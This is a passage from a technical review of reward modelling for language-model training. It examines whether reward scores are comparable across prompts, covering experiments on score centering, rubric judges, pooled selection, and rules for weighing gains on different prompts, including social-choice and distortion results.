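The correlation covers pairs from many prompts, so it gives some evidence about whether gaps are comparable. It improved but remained low, at 0.14 with 5,000 preferences and judgments from GPT-4.1-mini. The win rate in that setting was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for rating differences. No people judged preference strength in these experiments, so it is still unknown whether human judgments would be consistent across prompts.

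### Rubrics and judge models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric for each prompt that lists criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A judge model determines which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. The shared range of 0 to 1 doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

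Suppose a rubric for the medical question gives weight 3 to warning about the interaction and weight 1 to each of seven other criteria. An answer that meets every criterion except the warning scores 0.7. An answer to the question about Kentucky's capital might also score 0.7 because it lacks three minor points of style.

Adding criteria to a rubric can both shift scores and change their scale. For example, two responses might score 0.7 and 0.3 on a rubric with a total weight of 10. If criteria worth another 10 points are added and both responses meet them, the same responses score 0.85 and 0.65, which halves the gap between them.

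The choice of criteria can reverse the ranking of responses. Fu and colleagues give the example of a request to analyze every company on the NASDAQ, where one rubric rewards covering all the companies and another rewards explaining that this is impractical. They train with GRPO, which removes a rubric's offset and scale but can't correct a rubric that favors the wrong answer.

A judge's scores are easier to compare across prompts if they always estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that an answer is correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) has a model estimate this probability for mathematical answers, then adjusts the estimates using 1,024 labeled answers. If the estimates are calibrated, about 80% of answers that score 0.8 are correct. Training on this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%,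 compared with 76.9% for training with the correct answers.

But estimates that are calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of prompt. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Scores on hard problems were therefore too high, much as if those prompts had a positive offset.

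### Grading relative to the prompt

The main objection to all these methods is that people may judge a response by what its prompt allows. *HelpSteer2* defines a helpfulness rating of 4 as completely in line with what the prompt was asking for. Perfect answers about Kentucky's capital and about the two medicines would both receive a 4, although the answer about the medicines matters much more. Labelers also rate two responses to the same prompt side by side, which may encourage them to grade each against the other. If they graded the responses only relative to each other, average ratings would be the same on every prompt, and regression would have the same effect as centering.

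One reply is that judging a response against its request differs from judging it against other responses. Under HelpSteer2's definitions, a correct arithmetic answer should get a 4 and a half-finished proof about a 2, even if every other attempt at the proof is worse. Subtracting a reference response's score could reverse that order, as an earlier example showed. Ratings can therefore provide a common scale for how fully responses meet their requests, but not for how much each request matters.

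Developers can also ask labelers about properties that depend less on the request. A list of specific harms, like the one in Safe RLHF, leaves less room for relative grading than a general question about helpfulness. But labelers could still be stricter on prompts that sound dangerous.

A third option is to test for relative grading by having labelers compare responses they have already rated on different prompts. If they often prefer a response rated 2 on one prompt to a response rated 4 on another, the ratings don't share a standard. But if labelers are asked which response is better, they may again judge how well each one meets its own request. The ratings and comparisons would then agree without showing which response is more valuable.

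## Which scores prove comparable across prompts when tested?

Same-prompt comparisons don't determine a reward model's prompt offsets, but people disagree about whether this makes a trained network's offsets noise. P3O treats them as arbitrary and is designed to ignore them. Others think they may reflect what the underlying language model had already learned about good and bad text. Removing the offsets should make it easier to compare scores between prompts if the offsets are noise, and harder if they carry information.

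### Keeping the best responses from many prompts

*Poolwise* tests this with pooled selection, mainly on the validation set of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The set has 378 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers scored all 1,512 responses with a reward model, kept the top 30% (454 responses), and averaged the human ratings of those.

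The researchers then repeated the selection with centered scores. For each prompt, two small language models wrote six reference responses each, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these twelve from the scores of the four original responses. This subtraction never changes the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

With the original scores, six reward models selected responses with average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73. Centering the scores lowered this average for all six models.

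| Reward model | Training data | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses added | Average rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
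| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column equals the share replaced times the difference between the two average ratings. In the first row, 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centering shifted the selection away from prompts whose responses were mostly good. The top third of prompts by response rating lost 29 to 102 places in the selection, while the bottom third gained 28 to 91.

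The top three models test the dispute most directly, because they learned from comparisons that contain no information about offsets. If their offsets were noise, centering should have helped them. Instead, the two Skywork models lost more than any model trained on ratings, and Tulu lost about as much as URM.

Noise in the reference averages appears to explain only part of the loss. The researchers centered each score on one, two or three of the other rated responses to the same prompt. The loss shrank as the number grew, but extrapolating to an unlimited number still gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, assuming that noise adds to the loss in proportion to its variance.

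The losses also depend on the choice of references. When the references were six responses from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. The average reference score depends on both the reward model's offset for a prompt and how well the model that wrote the references handles that prompt, so no set of references isolates the offset.

The researchers also tried to improve on the original scores, which give equal weight to a prompt's reference average and a response's difference from it. They fitted separate weights for the two parts on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The fitted weights changed the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear improvement. A predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so gave every response to a prompt the same score, reached average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork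 models, it did better than a predictor that used only the centered scores.

The offsets were still far from ideal. If we kept each model's ranking within every prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Also correcting the rankings within prompts would add only 0.04 to 0.06 points, so most of the remaining error came from comparing prompts. However, these figures overstate what a real method could gain, because they treat a single annotator's ratings as exact.

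### Other datasets and judges

Repeat tests used two datasets with different measures of quality. RoSE contains eight systems' summaries of 500 news articles, and its quality score is the share of key facts that a summary includes. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a word limit, and six generated responses to each prompt.

On IFEval, centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model. On RoSE, it lowered the share of key facts included in the selected responses by up to 5 points for five of the six models, though only four of these declines were statistically clear. For the sixth, ArmoRM, the share rose by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.5. These datasets differ from HelpSteer in subject, source of responses and measure of quality, so the results don't explain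 why centering hurts less on some datasets than on others.

Scorers other than standard reward models showed the same pattern. WildReward, which learned from user satisfaction, lost 0.17 points on HelpSteer after centering. The language models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers asked for ratings, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

### Training the offsets directly

The experiments so far used finished reward models, which differ in many ways. The researchers behind *Poolwise* also trained their own models, changing only what the models could learn about offsets. They started from the squared-error loss on ratings. Let e_j be the score of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors over the n responses to a prompt. The average squared error is then

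(1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt's offset, because adding a constant to every score changes e_j and ē equally. The second term is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating, so it trains the offset.

The researchers trained three sets of models. The first used both terms. The second also used both, but they replaced each prompt's average rating in the second term with another prompt's average. The third used only the first term. A network can't predict shuffled averages, so it does best by giving every prompt the same average score, much as centering does.

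Qwen3 models of two sizes were trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with five random seeds for each version, and tested on 1,123 other prompts. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85.

| Average ratings used in training | Selected responses, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Selected responses, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
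| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Training with the correct averages gave the best selection at both sizes and with every seed. But the models trained without averages were the most accurate within prompts, so a developer who chose a model by that accuracy would have picked one that selects worse responses.

The models trained without averages still did much better than random selection, and only part of that advantage comes from ranking responses within prompts. In a related experiment, the researchers trained the 1.7B model on the difference between two ratings from HelpSteer2, again without averages. It selected responses with an average rating of 3.18 on HelpSteer, and centering its scores reduced this to 3.02. Its loss function provided no information about offsets, so the useful part of its offsets came from the network's generalization.

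In the HelpSteer2 experiments, training with the correct averages also beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training, with an average of 3.22 against 3.04. However, the two versions differed in more than their offsets. They ordered 21% of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently, compared with 15% to 19% for repeated runs of a single version.

### How much do scores and ratings vary between prompts?

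The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 when responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and 1 when all responses to a prompt have the same score. In the earlier example, with offsets of ±5 and a reward spread of 0.5, the share is 25/25.25, or 0.99.

| Dataset | Human helpfulness ratings | Six main reward models |
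|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

(An estimated share can be slightly negative by chance.)

Differences between prompts account for a larger share of the variation in scores than in ratings. On HelpSteer, inconsistent annotators could explain much of this gap, because their errors add variation within prompts and so lower the share for ratings. Correcting for these errors raises that share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were. On HelpSteer2, the share for ratings is near zero before correction, so the same correction can't explain the gap.

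As the previous section suggested, HelpSteer2's labelers may have graded each response relative to its prompt or to the other response. Their complexity ratings had a share of 0.63 on the same prompts, so they did record differences between prompts when rating a quality that required it. They rated the two responses one after the other, whereas HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently. But the two datasets also differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the responses, so we can't tell how much the rating procedure contributed.

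Some of the extra variation in scores does not appear in the human ratings. The researchers split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts in half by length. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, though the average human ratings for the two halves were almost the same. For 10 of the 17, the difference in scores was clearly larger than the difference in ratings, as we would expect from an arbitrary offset tied to prompt length.

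The share can't show which reward model selects better responses. Adding a suitable constant to each prompt's scores can produce almost any share without changing any ranking within a prompt, and those constants can be right or wrong. Among nine scorers, the one with the lowest share selected worse responses than the best scorer.

### Thresholds on a new dataset

A developer may want to choose a threshold once and keep every later response that scores above it. For each of the six reward models, the researchers set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of HelpSteer's prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and about 32% for the sixth.

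Keeping more responses isn't a mistake if the new dataset has better ones, but the share of kept responses rated below 2 usually rose too. For DPA-Mistral, it rose from 0.4% on the half used to set the threshold to 8% on HelpSteer2, though for four of the six models it stayed within five percentage points of its original value. A fixed threshold therefore worked well on new prompts from the same source, but didn't guarantee the same quality or number of kept responses on a different dataset.

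### Predicting a prompt's average score

Another way to test whether offsets are random is to try to predict them. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming. Five language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and three reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry loss scored them. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the average score of a language model's responses using only an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.

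On new prompts, the predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores from one of the reward models, depending on which language model wrote the responses. It also explained 19% to 50% of the variation within a single category, so it captured more than the difference between programming and chat prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that these averages are arbitrary under the Bradley–Terry model, but the predictor could not have explained this variation if the offsets were random.

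They offer two explanations as speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, so using one scale for all prompts may help a reward model generalize. Alternatively, labelers may dislike some responses, such as refusals, whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

An offset can be easy to predict and still be wrong, for example if it depends on prompt length. Each prompt's average score also reflects how well the language model answers it, so the experiment doesn't separate offsets from response quality. In *Poolwise*, a similar linear model explained only 7% to 31% of the variation in average scores on HelpSteer2, but those averages were much noisier because each prompt had only two responses.

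The result is encouraging for PPO, whose critic has to predict the offsets of new prompts from their text. Explaining half of the variance would leave a residual standard deviation 29% smaller than the original. The critic is much larger than a linear model, so it may do better.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, which means choosing a language model to answer each prompt. Their router picks the model with the highest predicted reward minus a penalty for the computing it uses. The router did better than always using the model with the best average score in the prompt's category. But this isn't evidence that the offsets are right, because an offset adds the same amount to every model's predicted reward on a prompt and so can't change the choice.

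The prompt scale can change which model a router chooses. Suppose a large model's answer is better than a small model's by one unit of quality, and the large model's cost penalty is 2 higher. With a prompt scale of 1, the predicted rewards differ by 1, which is less than the extra penalty, so the router uses the small model. With a scale of 3, they differ by 3, so it uses the large one.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

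Scores can also seem comparable because they depend too little on the prompt. A reward that depends only on the response has no prompt offsets, since the same text gets the same score whatever the prompt. An excellent recipe would score highly even as the answer to a question about medicines.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs that the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B can compare responses without relying on the prompt. They took pairs of responses from its training data and replaced the prompt with random others. The score gap within each pair stayed centered on its original value. Training doesn't prevent this, because the same two responses rarely appear together under more than one prompt, so a reward model can learn to tell them apart without the prompt.

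Their method splits each gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. If Δr(x) is the gap between the responses' scores under prompt x, the prompt-free gap c is the number for which

E_x[σ(Δr(x) − c)] = ½.

The average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to produce both responses. For example, if two prompts are equally likely and the gaps are 3 and 1, then c = 2, and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first response higher under both prompts, but the prompt-related gap for the second prompt favors the other response. Mao and colleagues use the method to train first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, which should keep the reward model from learning general preferences, such as one for long answers.

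A reward model can give off-topic responses lower scores and still rank two responses in nearly the same way whatever the prompt. *Poolwise* paired responses with random wrong prompts, and the average score of the six main reward models fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because the two tests measure different things. If two responses score 7 and 5 with the right prompt and 1 and −1 with a wrong one, both scores fall by 6 but the gap between them is still 2.

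*Poolwise* also scored every response with the same general instruction in place of its prompt. Scores still varied a lot between the original prompts, since responses to one prompt resemble each other. But a prompt's average score no longer predicted its average human rating well. On HelpSteer, the correlation between the two fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful information in the offsets therefore came mostly from scoring each response together with its prompt.

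### Why selection and policy training need different things

An offset can be correct and still be useless for training a policy. Suppose a reward model correctly scores two responses to one prompt at 4 and 3, and two responses to another at 1 and 0. If we keep the two highest-scoring responses, both come from the first prompt, and their average quality is 3.5. After centering, each prompt's responses score 0.5 and −0.5, so we keep the better response to each prompt, and the average quality is 2.5.

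Centering does not change the expected policy update or the optimal policy, except in the cases described earlier, such as conversations with several turns. However, it can make individual updates less noisy. With the same reward model, centering can thus make training more stable but selection worse.

Conversely, scores can be good at comparing prompts but poor at comparing responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels. Picking the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

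Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that agreement about responses to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had good responses on average. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts, and each judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts. Adjusting the scores with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the choices.

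A judge like this would be more useful for pooled selection than for policy training, which depends on differences within prompts. But Landesberg didn't train any policies, and his reference labels are only a proxy for quality. If the labels and the judge share a bias, such as scoring certain topics low, their scores could agree across prompts and still be wrong.

Better selection matters to developers only if it leads to a better model, and the only test of whether it does was inconclusive. *Poolwise* kept the top 30% of a training pool, once by original scores and once by centered scores, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection with DPO. Of all the responses selected either time, only 30% were selected both times. Yet both trained models won just 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, and neither of two judges preferred one to the other. The test could easily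 have missed a real difference, because training barely improved either model and, in one version of the experiment, the judges gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on at most 27% of prompts.

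## How should gains on different prompts be weighed?

A change to a policy can improve its answers to one prompt and worsen its answers to another. Whether training should make that change depends on how much a gain on each prompt is worth, and therefore on the ratio between the prompts' scales. Knowing the offsets accurately doesn't help, because a prompt's offset cancels when one of its rewards is subtracted from another to compute a gain.

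### What an average over prompts requires

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, start from a developer's preferences between whole policies instead of single responses. They assume that these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence. Independence means that a developer who prefers one policy to another keeps that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Under these assumptions, some reward function r exists for which the developer ranks policies by

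Σ_x Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y).

Another reward function r′ gives the same ranking if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The offset b(x) can differ between prompts, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. Averaging rewards over prompts therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero point, as long as the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. The sum has no separate term for how often a prompt occurs, so r reflects both the prompt's frequency and its importance.

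A developer who judges a policy by its worst prompt would reject independence. Suppose there are two prompts, and each of two policies answers a different one perfectly and fails on the other. The developer considers the policies equally bad but prefers a half-and-half mixture of them, which does moderately well on both prompts. No weighted average across prompts can represent that preference.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that same-prompt labels can't provide the common unit. Two developers may agree about every pair of responses to each of two prompts but prefer different policies, because one policy is better on the first prompt, the other is better on the second, and the developers disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those labels picks the same policy for both developers, which is the wrong policy for one of them.

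This would be harmless if the policy could give its best response to every prompt, because finding that response requires only the correct order, as Sun and colleagues note. With a KL penalty, more than the order matters. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two utility functions with the same order generally lead to different RLHF policies. Shared weights also create trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. Some of these increases may be ordinary generalization errors rather than trade-offs with other prompts.

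### Four rules for one choice

The policy from the earlier example must add warnings at the same rate to the question about Kentucky's capital and the one about the two medicines. The prompts are equally common, and the reference policy adds a warning half the time. On the Kentucky question, 95% of annotators prefer no warning, and on the medical question, 60% prefer one. The last row of the table is for a developer who has decided that a missing medical warning is 20 times as bad as a needless warning on the Kentucky question.

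| Rule | Gain from no warning, Kentucky | Gain from a warning, medicines | Better shared choice | What counts equally on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 2.94 | 0.41 | Never warn | A unit of log-odds in annotators' choices |
| Win rate against the other answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | Never warn | One annotator's vote |
| Equal spread | 2 | 2 | Tie | One standard deviation of the reference policy's scores |
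| Explicit stakes | 1 | 20 | Always warn | A unit of stated importance |

Quantile rewards also produce a tie, because they depend only on which answer scores higher.

A developer could instead multiply the gains from another rule by the stakes. If a missing medical warning is five times as bad, raw rewards still favor never warning (2.94 against 2.03), but win rates favor always warning (1.00 against 0.90). There is an argument for using win rates here. Suppose the majority's choice is truly better with probability p, and that choosing correctly gains s while choosing wrongly loses s. The expected gain is then

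ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s,

which is the win-rate gain times the stakes. But agreement of 60% doesn't always mean a 60% chance of being right. If most annotators don't know about the drug interaction, the developer should ask a pharmacist instead of giving the prompt less weight.

### Arguments for and against each rule

The best argument for raw rewards is that they give more influence to reliable judgments. If two independent advisers answer the same yes-or-no question and are right 95% and 60% of the time, Bayes' rule weights their answers by their log-odds of being right, 2.94 and 0.41. Raw rewards would be the right weights if different prompts provided evidence about one question, such as whether warnings are a good idea in general. *RESTRAIN* (2025) weights prompts by reliability. It samples several answers to each prompt from the reference policy and makes larger updates on prompts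 where more of the answers agree.

However, the two prompts contain different questions, and reliability does not measure how much is at stake in each, as the earlier comparison of a typo with a drug interaction showed.

Giving every prompt's rewards the same spread is a neutral choice for a developer who doesn't know why the spreads differ. No prompt gets more influence just because its labels were less noisy or its scores grew more during training. But equalizing the spreads also removes real differences in stakes between prompts, and it gives errors more weight on prompts whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

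Equalizing the spread also doesn't equalize every kind of influence. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines tasks where a response is either right or wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability ρ, the gradient of its success rate is ρ(1 − ρ) times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong responses. RLOO therefore weights this difference by ρ(1 − ρ), and GRPO weights it by √(ρ(1 − ρ)). A prompt with a 50% success rate gets about 25 times the weight of one with a 1% success rate under RLOO and about five times the weight under GRPO. The paper proposes one variant that weights all prompts equally and others that favor hard prompts. All these weights depend on the success rate, so they change during training even if the prompt's importance doesn't.

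Win rates are easy to interpret, since a win rate of 70% means people choose the policy's answer in 70% of comparisons. They also limit manipulation. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that if people only vote for a direction on each query, and more votes never make an option less likely to win, nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. If people also stated how much weight each query should get, they could exaggerate the importance of topics they care about.

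The objection to win rate is that it counts every win equally, however much the win matters. In an example by Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model has the higher win rate because it wins on two of the three prompts.

Of the four rules, only explicit weights represent importance directly. But somebody has to choose them, and a developer's guess may be worse than no adjustment. The weights must also reflect how important prompts are relative to one another. *Focal Reward* (2026) has GPT-4o assign importance weights to the criteria for judging each answer, then scales them to sum to one for every question. This can make factual accuracy count more than style within a question, but it doesn't make a medical question count more than a trivia question.

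### Eliciting the missing ratio

One judgment of indifference is enough to fix the ratio between two prompts. Let w_K and w_M be the weights that will multiply the raw rewards on the Kentucky and medical questions. Ask the developer to compare two improvements:

- removing a needless warning from every answer to the Kentucky question
- adding the missing warning to an extra share t of answers to the medical question.

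If the developer is indifferent when t is 5%, then

w_K × 2.944 = w_M × 0.405 × 0.05,

so w_M/w_K is about 145. This matches the stakes in the table, because 145 × 0.405 is 20 times 2.944. The judgment also sets the relative value of every other pair of responses to these prompts, provided that the raw gaps within each prompt are proportional to value. A second judgment about different responses to the same prompts can test this. If it gives a different ratio, the fitted gaps are not proportional to value.

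The question above is a choice between lotteries, since the extra 5% is the chance that a given answer improves. A developer could also compare bundles of corrections. They might be indifferent between correcting one medical answer and correcting 20 Kentucky answers, which gives the same ratio if 20 corrections are worth 20 times as much as one. If the judgments concern single answers, training must still account for how often each prompt occurs. If they concern whole policies in use, they already include frequency, and multiplying by it would count it twice.

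Setting the ratios for N prompts takes at least N − 1 such judgments. Comparing every prompt with one benchmark is safer than linking the prompts in a chain. If each judgment may be off by a factor of 2, the ratio between two prompts may be off by a factor of 4 with a common benchmark, but by a factor of 1,024 across a chain of ten judgments. For large datasets, developers would have to judge categories of prompts or train a model to predict the weights.

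Chittepu and colleagues propose comparing preferences by strength, which requires less precision. If a labeler judges the preference for a medical warning to be stronger than the preference for no Kentucky warning, w_M/w_K must exceed 7.3. Each judgment gives only a bound on this ratio, but comparisons with larger and smaller gaps narrow the range.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments about pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. The labelers reported that estimating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than choosing the better response. One pair with a high value (6.34 after rescaling) consisted of a complete answer about data structures and the error message "#NAME?". Another pair, with a value of 0.13, consisted of two acceptable explanations of the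 term "nuclear family".

Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), trains the policy so that the difference between two responses' scaled log-probability ratios matches the stated value. They tested it against labelers' preferences between whole policies, using pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts so that labelers could compare them directly. In 90.3% of 401 cases, CDPO favored the policy the labeler preferred, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

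They then trained Mistral-7B on the full dataset. The first five rows below show how often each model favored the preferred response, and the last shows its win rate against GPT-4.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
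| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it shifted the successes toward pairs that people valued more, as better weights should. But the two methods also use different loss functions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Training CDPO with the values shuffled among pairs would help separate the two causes.

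Money is also a flawed unit. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler on every prompt. A labeler who takes neither medicine may offer less for a correct answer than a patient would.

### Prompts compared with people

Economists have a similar problem when they compare utilities between people. A person's choices between lotteries determine their utility function only up to a zero point and a unit, so we can't tell from those choices whether Alice gains more from coffee than Bob does from beer. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. By this theorem, if a social preference satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is, then the social preference must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights,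 and neither does the requirement for a weighted average over prompts.

Economists have disagreed about whether such weights are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks social outcomes may need such comparisons.

Arrow's doubt applies less to prompts. One developer can have preferences about both prompts and reveal them in a single choice, whereas Alice's choices don't reveal how her gains compare with Bob's. Whitfill and Slocum therefore compare prompts with possible states of the world rather than with people. A policy is like a plan that specifies an outcome for each state, and the value of an outcome can depend on the state, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The problem of comparing people's gains returns if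 the weights should reflect what many users want. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which gives every labeler the same spread even if some care more than others.

Philosophers have also studied rules that set a common scale without asking anyone for a ratio. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* applies them to uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Range normalization gives each theory's best option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. Sen objected to using it to compare people because other rules are just as symmetric, such as setting the worst option to 0 and the sum over all options to 1. The paper tentatively favors giving each theory's values equal variance, because equally credible theories should have equal influence and range depends only on the two most extreme options.

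The choice between range and variance normalization also affects how gains on different prompts are weighed. Suppose responses to one prompt score 0 or 1 equally often. On a second prompt, 49% of responses score 0, 49% score 1, 1% score −4.5 and 1% score 5.5. A gap of 1 on the second prompt counts a tenth as much as the same gap on the first under range normalization, but 58% as much under variance normalization.

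The philosophical argument for equal variance supports rescaling a theory once across all decisions, so that some decisions can still have higher stakes than others. If we treat a reward model as the theory and prompts as the decisions, this corresponds to global normalization, not to dividing by each prompt's own spread. But global normalization preserves real differences in stakes only if the reward model's scores already have the same unit on every prompt, and labels that compare responses to the same prompt don't ensure that.

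Fairness is also a weaker reason to give equal influence to prompts than to people, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a prompt or a moral theory. A developer who wants to be fair to users should give each user equal influence. Weighting prompts equally would give a user who sends 100 prompts 100 times the influence of a user who sends one.

With enough prompts, precise weights may be unnecessary. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, one can often estimate total utility accurately from very noisy comparisons of utility between people. Random errors in prompt scales would also tend to cancel when a shared choice affects thousands of prompts. They wouldn't cancel if formatting questions were consistently easier to judge than medical ones, and a thousand prompts of each kind would reproduce the error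 in the two-prompt example.

### What comparisons can guarantee

Even with a common unit, comparisons may not be enough to identify the policy with the highest average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users who disagree about responses to one prompt. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(κ[u(y₁) − u(y₂)]), where κ is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces.

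If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

however many users take part. D is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10. The loss comes from the flattening of the logistic function, which hides how strong a strong preference is.

For example, let κ = 5 and suppose that 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining users get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. The minority almost always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons with each alternative and looks no better than the others in the labels, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times as high as theirs.

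Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, achieves the lowest possible distortion, D. RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion can approach κ or more when κ is large, though it never exceeds D². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with κ.

Gölz and colleagues extend the argument to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where the alternatives are whole models and each vote comes from a random user with a random prompt. The average now covers prompts as well as people, but the bound still assumes that utilities range from 0 to 1 on every prompt and that κ is constant. Without a limit on how much stakes differ, no such guarantee is possible. In the warning example, the labels are the same whether a missing medical warning is 20 or 20,000 times as bad as a needless one. A policy that never warns achieves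 1/20 of the value of one that always warns in the first case, and 1/20,000 in the second.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid weighing groups of users against each other. Their policy takes a user's groups as input, and with enough data it comes within a factor of D of the best fixed policy for every group at once, even if groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, their policy's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

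A developer could set similar targets for categories of prompts, such as at least half of the possible improvement in each. If one policy can meet all the targets, the developer doesn't need a ratio for weighing one category against another. When both questions share a single warning rate, a rate of 50% achieves exactly half of the possible improvement on each. If the developer wants 80% on both, no rate meets both targets, and the developer must again judge their relative importance to choose which one to miss.
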